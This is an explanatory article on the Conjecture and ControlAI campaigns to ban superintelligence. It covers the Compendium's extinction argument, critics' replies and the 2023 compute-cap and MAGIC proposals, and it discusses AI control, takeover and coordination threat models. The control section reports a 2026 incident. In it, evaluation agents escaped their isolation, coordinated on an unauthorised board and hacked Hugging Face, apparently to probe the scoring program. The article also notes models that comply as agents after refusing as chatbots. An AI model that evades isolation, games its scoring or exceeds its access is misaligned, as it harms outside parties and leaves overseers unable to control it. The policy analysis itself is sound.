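# The campaigns by Conjecture and ControlAI leaders to prohibit superintelligence

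## Who runs the campaigns and what they want prohibited

Since 2023 a small group around two London organisations, the AI company Conjecture and the non-profit ControlAI, has asked governments to ban the development of superintelligence. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that exceeds humans across most cognitive work. The campaigners believe such a system could kill all humans. They want each country to ban its development at home and then work for an international agreement. By September 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States had taken up the idea in bills, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME.

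The campaign's home page, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, calls only for a prohibition on developing superintelligent systems, which would leave most AI alone. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a September 2026 column published with the British radio station LBC, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, called AI in general "vital for defence, science, and economic competitiveness" and said that his group's draft American bill would let that work continue. ControlAI does not support moratoriums on AI data centres and rejects deregulation, because it says neither deals with the extinction risk. It judges a policy by whether it would stop everyone from building superintelligence, including American companies, foreign governments and non-state groups.

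Miotti also rejects a slowdown. When the heads of three leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for "pacing" the development of AI in September 2026, he replied in the LBC column that a slower path to superintelligence does nothing about the threat at the end of it. Many people who favour a slowdown hope the extra time would produce a way to control such a system, and if it did, his reply would not hold. A fortnight after the first British bill, Miotti argued the point again in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), a TIME article that urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

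ControlAI and Miotti have described what they want prohibited in different ways. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's guide to lobbying lawmakers directly, describes superintelligence as "systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined". In the LBC column, Miotti described swarms of fully autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. On a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, he argued for a global ban on AI that can outsmart and overpower humans. The first description refers only to intelligence, while the other two add power over people. Officials enforcing a ban could not wait to find out whether a finished system can be controlled, because by then the harm might be done. The group's policy papers therefore also target precursors, the skills and research aims that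 bring superintelligence nearer.

### The founders and their present posts

Connor Leahy, the best-known of the campaigners, is a German-American researcher who first became known for giving away AI models, though he has since changed his mind about releasing them. In 2019, as a student, he built a system in his dormitory room to train a model similar to GPT-2, a text generator whose full version OpenAI had at first held back. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that met on the chat platform Discord, to make an open copy of OpenAI's next model, GPT-3. The group released The Pile, a large collection of training text, in December 2020, followed by the language models GPT-Neo in March 2021, GPT-J-6B that June and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. GPT-J-6B was the world's largest open GPT-3-style model when it was released.

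Leahy then founded Conjecture with Black and Gabriel Alfour. Accounts of the founding date range from late 2021 to March 2022, and Conjecture (2022) announced the company on 8 April 2022. Leahy was chief executive. Plural, a venture capital firm that invested in the company, lists Alfour as chief operating officer and Black as chief technology officer.

Only part of the group came out of EleutherAI, though press coverage can give the impression that all of it did. Conjecture described its founders and early staff as "mostly" EleutherAI alumni and named Adam Shimi, who now researches policy for ControlAI, among those who had been independent researchers. Alfour was not one of EleutherAI's three founders. Plural's profile mentions an EleutherAI past only for Leahy, but it also omits Black's, so it doesn't show whether Alfour ever took part. Miotti is known to have come to the campaign through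 Conjecture, and his ControlAI biography lists no post at EleutherAI.

Miotti worked at Conjecture before he founded ControlAI, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. An unreviewed Wikipedia draft, which is weak evidence, gives his job at Conjecture as Head of Strategy and Governance. He is still ControlAI's chief executive. Leahy advised ControlAI for years while he ran Conjecture. In March 2026 he announced that the Conjecture project was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI as its US Director. The campaign's two most visible spokesmen now both work for ControlAI, a non-profit.

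### How the organisations are connected

Conjecture began as a research company working on alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue the goals people intend. The founders chose a for-profit company with products to sell because they thought it was the quickest way to raise money while staying free to do research, and they kept complete control of it. Early backers included the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, the brothers Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of a cryptocurrency exchange. Ian Hogarth invested on behalf of Plural. Venture capitalists put in about $10 million in the company's early years. Unlike EleutherAI, Conjecture kept its results private by default, and every paper or post had to pass an internal review for information that might be dangerous to spread.

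ControlAI has no investors to repay. According to its *About Us*, it operates in Britain as a private company limited by guarantee, a common legal form for non-profits, and in the United States as a 501(c)(4), a tax category for non-profits that may lobby more freely than charities. The two organisations are linked mostly by people who moved from Conjecture to ControlAI: Miotti, Shimi and finally Leahy.

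A third organisation, Torchbearer Community, works in the same circle, but its ties to the other two are much harder to establish. ControlAI's descriptions of its own legal form, staff and work in Britain and America do not mention Torchbearer and give no sign of shared funding.

ControlAI does not name its donors there either. In the German parliament's lobby register, the group's Washington office reported gifts and donations as its main income for February to December 2025. The office reported no spending on lobbying under the register and named Miotti as its only representative.

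The backer most often in dispute is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and later invested in AI companies. Ji (2026), in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, a newsletter article hostile to the campaign, describes ControlAI's only publicly named funder as the man who led Anthropic's Series A, an early funding round that Tallinn led in 2021. Ji finds it suspicious that money from an Anthropic investor supports a campaign to write AI law. However, Ji has withdrawn the claim in the article's title and now accepts TIME's account, in which ControlAI wrote the British bill and was only consulted on the American one. The suspicion also fits poorly with the campaign's demands. ControlAI wants to outlaw superintelligence, which it accuses the AI companies of racing towards, and Miotti has publicly rejected the milder policy that Anthropic's chief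 executive proposed.

Another complaint concerns ControlAI's candour about existential risk. The group did not always lead with superintelligence. When it published its policy plan A Narrow Path in 2024, it promised on its website to control deepfakes, scaling (building ever larger models) and foundation models (the general-purpose systems on which other products rest), according to the podcast episode *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti*. A critic on an online forum later called ControlAI's leaders "consistently deceptive" about existential risk. Miotti replied by pointing to a 2023 article he wrote for TIME, in which he called for international coordination to prevent that risk. The article shows that he had put his main concern in print early on, but not how clearly ControlAI told supporters of each later campaign that an issue such as deepfakes was one part of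 a larger programme.

### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that exceeds that level. People in the field use both terms loosely. Plural, for instance, described AGI as a machine "more intelligent than us", which is close to what ControlAI now calls superintelligence. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, from the news site Common Dreams, defined superintelligence more strictly, as a self-improving AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every domain.

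The line between the two matters to the campaign because Leahy himself has described a danger that falls below it. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), he asked listeners to imagine a thousand copies of a system as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, each reasoning ten times as fast as a human, never sleeping and caring about nobody. He thought this would probably be enough to destroy the world, or at least to start a third world war, though no single copy would be cleverer than the cleverest humans. Miotti's "swarms" would plausibly cover such a case, but a ban on systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined" might not.

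Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later, so a rule for "frontier" systems needs criteria for recognising them.

One common way is to count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Modern AI models are neural networks, and Leahy told Clearer Thinking that engineers grow them more than they write them. A model consists of billions of numbers, its parameters or weights. During training a computer shows the model a huge amount of text and adjusts those numbers little by little until the model predicts the text well. For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

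training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Roughly two of those operations go to making the prediction and four to working out how to adjust the parameters. A model with six billion parameters, about the size of GPT-J-6B, would need some 1.4 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP) to train on 400 billion tokens. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule, a licence or a ban applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 700 times the figure above. Regulators like such thresholds because developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. Compute is only a stand-in for ability, though,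 and better methods can get more ability out of the same amount.

When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies or switch them off. Leahy told Clearer Thinking about a visitor to his Discord server who had downloaded an open model and connected it to the command line of his own computer, where it tried to install software. The experiment both amused and alarmed Leahy.

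ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan combines licensing with red lines. Licensing requires a regulator's permission before anyone trains or deploys certain AI systems, while a red line is a prohibition that no safeguard can lift. The plan would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and prohibit some dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and the automation of AI research. Before running a model, companies would have to demonstrate that it will not use a forbidden capability. Advanced AI development short of the red lines would need a licence.

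### Main steps, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Leahy signs an open letter that asks AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| May 2023 | Leahy signs the Statement on AI Risk, which ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| Autumn 2023 | Leahy and ControlAI press for a pause on AGI around the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November |
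| October 2024 | ControlAI publishes A Narrow Path, its plan for licences, prohibitions and new institutions; Leahy and colleagues publish The Compendium, their case that superintelligence would end in extinction |
| November 2024 | ControlAI starts to brief UK parliamentarians one by one |
| Early 2025 | More than 20 UK parliamentarians support the campaign within three months of its start |
| Mid-2025 | ControlAI starts to brief members of the US Congress and their staff |
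| October 2025 | Public figures from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice sign an open letter for a prohibition on superintelligence |
| December 2025 | The Guardian reports that scores of UK parliamentarians have joined the call to regulate the most powerful AI |
| March 2026 | Leahy announces the end of Conjecture and becomes ControlAI's US Director |
| June 2026 | Lord Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary who advises ControlAI, calls for a British ban and a coalition of states to extend it |
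| Early September 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a US bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September 2026 | Alex Sobel MP introduces the UK bill, which would ban superintelligence at home and commit Britain to seek an international ban |
| 23 September 2026 | Miotti calls in TIME for governments to prohibit superintelligence |
| Late November 2026 | Representative Yassamin Ansari urges Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams reports |

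## The Compendium's argument that superintelligence would end in extinction

Leahy and Alfour wrote *The Compendium*, published in October 2024, with Andrea Miotti, Adam Shimi and Chris Scammell, a colleague from Conjecture. They tried to put the whole argument about AI and extinction in one place, for readers with no technical knowledge. On a Future of Life Institute podcast that November, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, Leahy said the idea was his, though he probably did not contribute the most. He explained that the arguments had been scattered across blog posts and interviews, often in jargon that outsiders couldn't follow. He also wanted to criticise organisations that, in his view, other people in the field had reasons not to criticise.

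On the Compendium's front page, Leahy and colleagues argue that if companies build AIs that outsmart humanity, "it would be game over", because nobody knows how to keep control of them. The full argument has five steps.

1. Developers grow modern AI systems and do not write them, so they don't understand what they have made.
2. Intelligence can be mechanised. It consists of tasks, and machines can do more of them every year.
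3. An AI that can do everything a person can do on a computer can also do AI research. It would soon lead to superintelligence, and then to something far beyond that.
4. Nobody knows how to control such a system, and nobody is likely to find out in time.
5. A superintelligence that nobody controls would displace humanity, much as humans have displaced other species.

The Compendium first defines AGI as an intelligence that exceeds that of humans. A few paragraphs later, it says that an AI able to do every human task on a computer would "functionally be AGI". The argument requires only the second kind of AI, since people do AI research on computers.

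### Grown systems and the measurement of intelligence

Leahy said in the Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI* that making a model is "more like we're poking something in a Petri dish" than writing code. When ordinary software has a fault, a programmer can look for the faulty line and change it, but a language model has no such line. Its developer can train it further and test whether the fault is gone, but only in situations that somebody thought to test.

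Few researchers would dispute this description, but a grown system may still be controllable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. On LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk write, a reader responded to the authors' summary by comparing developers with a government trying to control its generals. The government cannot plan the generals' childhoods, read their minds or edit them, the reader wrote, while developers have far better tools for shaping a model. Growing a system makes it hard to verify, but how hard it is to control depends on how good those tools become.

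Leahy and colleagues accept that nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, and they dismiss most of the debate over whether AGI is possible as pseudoscience. They base their claim about intelligence on AI's track record, arguing that it has passed one human benchmark after another at a growing pace, and that each task machines take over narrows the gap with humans.

A long list of automated tasks might still be a poor measure of intelligence. Leahy and Alfour defended their document in March 2025 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, in an episode also called *The Compendium*. The works cited there included ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet holds that intelligence is how efficiently a system picks up new skills. By that definition, a model could pass any number of exams because of its enormous training and still have little intelligence. He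 designed the puzzles so that memorised skill would be of little use.

The puzzles now give less reason for doubt. When the third version came out in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the best AI model scored about 0.5%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7% under standard conditions. The foundation did not claim that the model was AGI, but anyone who expected this kind of task to hold machines back for long has had to reconsider.

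Many forecasters expect AGI much later than the campaigners do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports a median forecast of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters (forecasters with strong records), assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Its definition of AGI was demanding, requiring an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even if the late dates are right, they weaken the campaign's case for urgency more than its argument that superintelligence would end in extinction, because a later superintelligence would be no easier to control unless people used the extra time to learn how.

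### From human-level AI to superintelligence

If an AI can do the work of an AI researcher, its developers can run many copies of it to help build a better system, which will be a better researcher in turn. Leahy and colleagues think that an AI about as intelligent as all of humanity could surpass human science in every field within weeks or months. They expect few obstacles because they think current progress comes from brute force and is limited by resources, and hardly at all by ideas.

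If resources are the limit, though, the speed of the process depends on how fast companies can get chips and electricity, and readers found that the authors had been careless with the numbers. The document compared the electricity used in training modern AI to a year's consumption in up to 1,000 average American households. A commenter worked the figure out for Llama-3-405B, a large model that Meta had released that year:

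- Training took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations at roughly 3.75 × 10⁻¹² joules each.
- That comes to 1.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or some 41 million kilowatt-hours.
- At 10,800 kilowatt-hours per household, it would supply about 3,800 households for a year.

The same commenter calculated that a cluster of 100,000 chips, such as the one xAI had built in Memphis, draws as much power as 121,000 households. The authors promised to check and correct the figures. The larger numbers are hard to reconcile with an intelligence explosion that takes weeks, since power stations take longer than that to build. An AI that got more out of existing chips could avoid this problem, at least for a while.

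This was speculation in 2024, but AI companies have since begun to publish measurements of how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company has found no sustained doubling of the pace of development.

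The two findings are compatible, as a standard formula from computing shows. If AI takes over a share *f* of a job and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before, then

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 26%, work could go at most 1.35 times as fast. That limit rises to 2 times at 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. The model is crude, because AI also helps people with the work they still lead, and the work AI leads is not instant. But it shows why slow acceleration now is poor evidence about how much work will speed up later. The authors' prediction is about the final stage, when almost nothing is left for people to do, and nobody has observed that yet.

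Outside checks suggest that the hard part of research is still left to people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions from papers written for a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, a trade news site, people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. AI is already a productive research assistant, but its judgement about what is worth finding out remains unproven.

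Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that even a strong AI research assistant would change the world quickly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), perhaps the best-known reply to arguments of this kind, distinguishes between new AI methods, the products that firms build with them, and the use that people and organisations make of those products, which are often conflated. Each takes time. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors, even though the motors already worked. Hospitals, banks and courts have good reasons to be slow, since their mistakes can do serious harm and they are legally accountable for them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

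This objection is strong against predictions about jobs and growth, but weaker against the Compendium, whose loop runs inside a few AI companies that can adopt their own inventions almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in part that much useful knowledge comes only from using a system in the real world, where errors do harm and people have to be careful. The disagreement then depends on how much an AI can learn about the world from inside a data centre.

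### Whether anyone could control it

Leahy and colleagues are pessimistic about control partly because they define alignment so broadly. They argue that before anyone could give an AI the right goals, somebody would have to establish what people want, reconcile the wants of different cultures and countries, and predict the consequences of acting on them. They think this would take breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel Prize and billions or trillions of dollars. One reader replied that most of this work is unnecessary because developers could train an AI to follow a constitution with rules for settling conflicts between values and for amending itself, as national constitutions have. This would make the problem of values much smaller, but it would not help with an AI that only appears to follow its constitution.

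The Compendium expresses little faith in existing safety research. It argues that much of this research consists of training away one bad behaviour after another, which teaches a model to hide its faults without fixing them. Even attempts to understand a model's inner workings, it says, may help companies build stronger models. It also argues against relying on AI to do the safety research, because people would still have to check the results, and it compares them to preschoolers marking the work of a million Einsteins. A sceptical reader expected no such sudden gap and thought it more likely that clever scientists would check the work of somewhat cleverer ones, who would have to show all their reasoning and pass tests in extreme situations.

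Readers also argued over whether training away bad behaviour works. One doubted the authors' claim and thought that good behaviour learned in one setting does carry over to others. A researcher replied with three new papers, including one of their own. The papers reported that chat models that refuse to explain how to do something harmful will often do it when run as agents, with tools that let them act. The doubter pointed out that one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had still refused in 85% of cases. The researcher conceded that some smarter models do better but still found the gap worrying. The exchange took place in 2024, when nobody in it had seen what large groups of agents would do.

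Narayanan and Kapoor think controlling AI is a more ordinary problem than either side of that argument supposes. Engineers already restrict what a dangerous system can reach, watch it while it runs and fit devices that cut it off when something goes wrong. They also argue that an AI would have to do small jobs well before anyone gave it important ones, so a system that badly misread its instructions would fail long before it could do much damage.

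Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an evaluation of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that a swarm of its agents had probably been responsible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, which METR thought a better explanation than an attempt to steal the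 answers.

The agents' ability to hack is unsurprising, since OpenAI was testing them on it. But they also got around their isolation, and OpenAI didn't discover the attack until a week after it ended, which raises more doubt about ordinary control. The motive also fits the Compendium's view that an AI need not be hostile to do harm. On the other hand, trying to understand a score is very different from seeking power. About 500 agents stayed out of the attack, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew what had happened. People could also still stop these systems, whereas the Compendium's claim is about systems they couldn't stop. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly point out that the failure came to light in testing, which is where they would want it. But the test harmed an outside company, so a developer can't assume that testing is safe.

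### Why loss of control would mean extinction

Humans are driving many other species to extinction, mostly without ill will, as when they clear a forest for the land. Leahy and colleagues expect a superintelligence to treat people the same way, reshaping the world for its own purposes while people are too weak to prevent it. They think an AI's power and autonomy make it dangerous, whatever its intentions.

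The argument relies mainly on this analogy, and several readers thought the analogy was too weak to support it. One pointed out that it could also support the opposite conclusion, because as people have grown richer and more knowledgeable they have set up nature reserves and even tried to bring back the mammoth. Another, who had read the opening and skimmed the rest, found no detailed argument for extinction. The authors replied that several people, especially very technical readers, had told them the same and that they were working on it. When a reader wanted them to admit early on how strange the claim sounds, one of them answered that such hedging makes a writer seem far more uncertain and defensive than he wants to.

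The document also used chess to show how hopeless a contest with a superior mind would be. It gave an average player rated 1200 odds of one in a million against a grandmaster rated 2500, and essentially no chance against the best program, rated 3600. The standard formula for chess ratings gives the weaker player an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

per game, where *d* is the difference in ratings and a draw counts as half a point. Against the grandmaster that is about one point in 1,800 games. One in a million is roughly the figure for the program. The slip hardly matters to the point, and a reader's other objection matters more: chess is perfectly predictable, whereas in the real world tiny errors of measurement can grow until no forecast is any good, however clever the forecaster. That does limit a superintelligence. But it limits people too, and to win a conflict the AI would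 only need to cope with uncertainty better than they do.

The longest argument on the forum was about armies. The reader who had compared models with generals observed that armies could overthrow most governments but usually don't. This reader concluded that the strong do not always rule the weak, and that a powerful AI might have something like a cockpit from which a person steers it. Someone replied that generals are held back by the need for cooperation, because a coup takes thousands of people, each of whom has to guess whether the others will join. A third participant used this reply against the campaigners, arguing that a billion copies of some future model would face the same difficulty, and that talk of "the AI" seizing power assumes they would all act as one.

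Unlike soldiers in an army, however, copies of a model share the same parameters, as another reader pointed out, and a developer can make the same change to millions of them at once. When the agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, they coordinated on a large scale without anyone's permission, although well over a third of them did not join in. The case gives some support to both sides, and perhaps a little more to those who feared coordination, since the agents were supposed to have no contact.

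The participant who doubted the coup still expected AIs to come to hold most of the world's wealth and power, but lawfully, as institutions adapted to them. Humans might keep up by enhancing their own minds, or keep their place through law, tradition and trade. Others thought this too optimistic. They argued that once machines do every job more cheaply, people will have little to offer in trade except their land and other property, and an AI that doesn't care about them will have some reason to take it. People would then survive only if the AI's values included them.

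This leaves the case for extinction weaker than the case for losing control. If machines do all the work and make the decisions that matter, it is hard to see how people would stay in control. Extinction also requires the AI to be indifferent, or nearly indifferent, to people, and the Compendium gives less support for that claim. Its critics noted that present systems understand the nuances of their instructions and do not pursue a single goal at any cost. One sympathetic reader advised that the Compendium stop trying to prove that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because it would be enough to show that it would disempower humanity and might have reasons to kill. A ban could rest on that more modest claim, since few people would agree to lose control of their future permanently, even if they expected to live.

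### Who drives the race, and why the authors distrust the remedies

If superintelligence is so dangerous, why is anyone building it? *Can Humanity Survive AI* reports that Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, said in a public debate, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." *The Compendium* answers the question by describing the people involved, whom it divides into five overlapping groups.

Leahy described the groups on the Future of Life Institute podcast. Utopists, among whom he counted Anthropic and many people at OpenAI, think they must build AGI first because they are the ones who would use it well. Big Tech companies want power and supply most of the money. Accelerationists believe that technology is always good. A small group of zealots would welcome the replacement of humanity by machines. Leahy's example was Google co-founder Larry Page, who is said to have called Elon Musk a "speciesist"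 for siding with humans, though the story comes from Musk's side. Opportunists go wherever they can make money and were previously in blockchain. Leahy said the utopists started the race and Big Tech has been taking it over by funding it.

Leahy doesn't think most of these people are wicked. A company head who fears that a rival will build AGI carelessly has a reason to build it first, and one who refuses leaves the field to people who worry less. For the same reason, he gives little weight to AI executives' reassurances, just as he would not take an oil executive's word on climate change. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it also applies to critics. Leahy said on the podcast that his money did not really depend on anyone, although he was then running a company that had taken venture capital.

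Leahy also compared the AI companies with the tobacco industry, which spent years calling for more research to delay regulation. As evidence he described a Senate hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about the survival of humanity. Blumenthal supposed that Altman had meant jobs, and by Leahy's account Altman agreed. The record of the hearing, held in May 2023, shows that Altman did answer by talking about jobs, but later in the session he said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. He did not mention extinction, so Leahy's complaint is still partly justified.

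In the same interview, Leahy said that if he were the head of Anthropic, he would go to the president, the United Nations and every newspaper that would listen, and ask for help in stopping everybody at once. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI moved a little way in that direction in September 2026 when they called for pacing, but they did not ask anyone to stop them.

Other critics of the industry agree that ideology matters but divide the camps differently. Torres's *TESCREAL* summarises a 2024 paper, written with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, that traces the race to a family of movements including transhumanism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and many have taken up AI risk. Leahy also counts effective altruists among the utopists. But Gebru and Torres see the fear of extinction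 by AI as a product of the same family, which would make Leahy a dissenting member of the movement he attacks. That origin would not settle whether the fear is justified. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* objects on more practical grounds that talk of AGI gives the technology "a veneer of inevitability" and governments an excuse to ignore the harm that AI does now. The campaigners would reject the charge of inevitability, since they want to stop AGI, but they have adopted the companies' belief that it is near.

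Leahy and colleagues think the race is driven mainly by the belief that AI will bring extreme power to whoever builds it first. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, which Alfour and Miotti later wrote with Amadori and Behrens, calls this belief the dominance doctrine. It sets it beside two others, that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and that AI will take over much human work without overturning civilisation. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is closest to the last of these. The classification shows that someone can reject the race for two incompatible reasons: the winner would lose control of the AI, or the AI would bring much less power than the racers think.

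The Compendium criticizes what it calls the reactive framework for governing AI, in which companies build stronger models, test them for danger and promise to act once they find it. This puts the burden of proof on the people who worry about AI, whereas the makers of other hazardous products usually have to show that their products are safe. The Compendium argues that a warning would be unlikely to unite people, because they tend to explain away each advance in AI after it happens. It also describes the open release of models as an obstacle to control.

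A reader objected that responsible scaling policies, in which companies set out safeguards for levels of capability that their models have not yet reached, are the opposite of reactive. That is a fair description, but the companies wrote the policies and could rewrite them, and the reader agreed that it was bad to have no plan for government enforcement. One of the Compendium's authors told another commenter that a plan should keep people safe from superintelligence at least if everyone carries it out in full. He thought the companies' policies failed this more basic test because they include little about what happens after a company detects something dangerous. The Compendium itself mostly asked readers to learn about the problem, talk about it and press their governments. He pointed to A Narrow Path as a plan that might pass the test.

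## The first campaigns for binding limits, 2023 and 2024

The campaigners had proposed a plan to governments a year before they wrote the Compendium. In October 2023, Miotti published *Taking control* (2023), a paper advising the leaders due to attend the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, credits the paper and a companion draft treaty to Miotti and Akash Wasil. Miotti blamed the extinction risk on scaling and called for a worldwide limit on training compute, a single international laboratory for the most advanced AI, and a rule that companies prove a system safe before they build it.

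### A compute cap and a single laboratory

The limit had two tiers. Only the international laboratory could train a model above an upper threshold. Between the upper threshold and a lower one, a company could train a model only if it first convinced a regulator that the extinction risk was acceptably low. Smaller models would need no permission. Miotti proposed an upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which he described as around the size of ChatGPT, and gave no figure for the lower one.

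This was strict even in 2023. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta had released that July, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb its training took

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

so it would just have been legal. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI had been selling since March, are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twenty times the cap. Governments would have had to forbid companies to train models of a kind they were already selling, which is harder to ask for than a freeze at the current frontier.

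Miotti supported the 10²⁴ threshold with an old forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the human brain in the 2020s, GPT-4's exam scores, and experts' predictions that AGI was a few years away. These are reasons for a cap near the level of the time, but they don't justify 10²⁴ specifically. The paper also says twice that a threshold set too low could allow AGI to be built, when the danger would come from one set too high. The threshold would also have to fall as training methods improved.

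The laboratory was to be called the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Under the plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), member states would make cloud-computing companies block any training run over the limit, and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out. Inside MAGIC, researchers would begin with models at about GPT-4's level and try to build one that was just as capable and provably safe. They would move on to something stronger only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work in separate groups on machines with no connection to the internet, under "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for leaking secrets. The paper suggested Singapore as a site because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

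They acknowledged several weaknesses. One laboratory would probably make slower progress than many, but a small network of laboratories would be harder to secure. Letting every country take part would conflict with keeping secrets. They also admitted that there was little evidence for the safer designs MAGIC was supposed to develop, such as Cognitive Emulation, Conjecture's own research programme. They cited the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large project can stay secret, but Soviet spies inside it passed on the design of the bomb. They did not discuss whether states would ever agree to a moratorium.

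The plan allowed MAGIC to build more powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it was safe to do so, so it did not yet ban superintelligence as a red line. Someone who believes that nobody can control such a system might object to letting even one laboratory try. Miotti answered that a laboratory without competitors could wait.

Companies working below the cap would have had most difficulty proving that their systems were safe. Miotti suggested that a regulator might require a developer to explain how its system reaches conclusions, know every fact the model has learned, and show that tricking the model past its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. At the very least, he argued, governments should demand compelling evidence that the system would not deceive people of its own accord. He acknowledged that AI experts did not know how to provide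 such proof, so the middle tier would have worked as a second ban until they found out. He based the requirement on nuclear safety, where American regulators limit how much a reactor may raise the cancer risk of people living nearby. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for AI systems.

His most practical suggestion was what he called a kill switch. A government would register large training runs, watch for signs of danger, and keep a direct line to the companies and their computing suppliers so it could order them to stop. It would hold a drill every few months, such as having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. One country could do this without waiting for a treaty.

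### The campaign against responsible scaling

Miotti wanted the summit to reject a rival idea, the responsible scaling policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined it as a document stating what level of capability an AI developer can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop until those protections improve. Anthropic had adopted the first such policy in September 2023, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels with stricter precautions at each higher level.

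Miotti had five objections:

1. The burden of proof is the wrong way round, since a company may carry on until a test shows that its model is dangerous.
2. Nobody enforces the policy, and a company may break it if it thinks a less careful competitor is getting ahead.
3. The safeguards for the most powerful systems do not exist.
4. A company need not say in advance what it will do when it finds a danger.
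5. The tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

The fourth is too sweeping. Paul Christiano, who helped develop responsible scaling policies at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described Anthropic's policy in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. The policy specified test results that would move a model up a level, and it set a concrete goal for protecting the next level's models from theft. But its plans were vaguer for more dangerous models, and one participant in the online dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called the policy an IOU on the most important questions.

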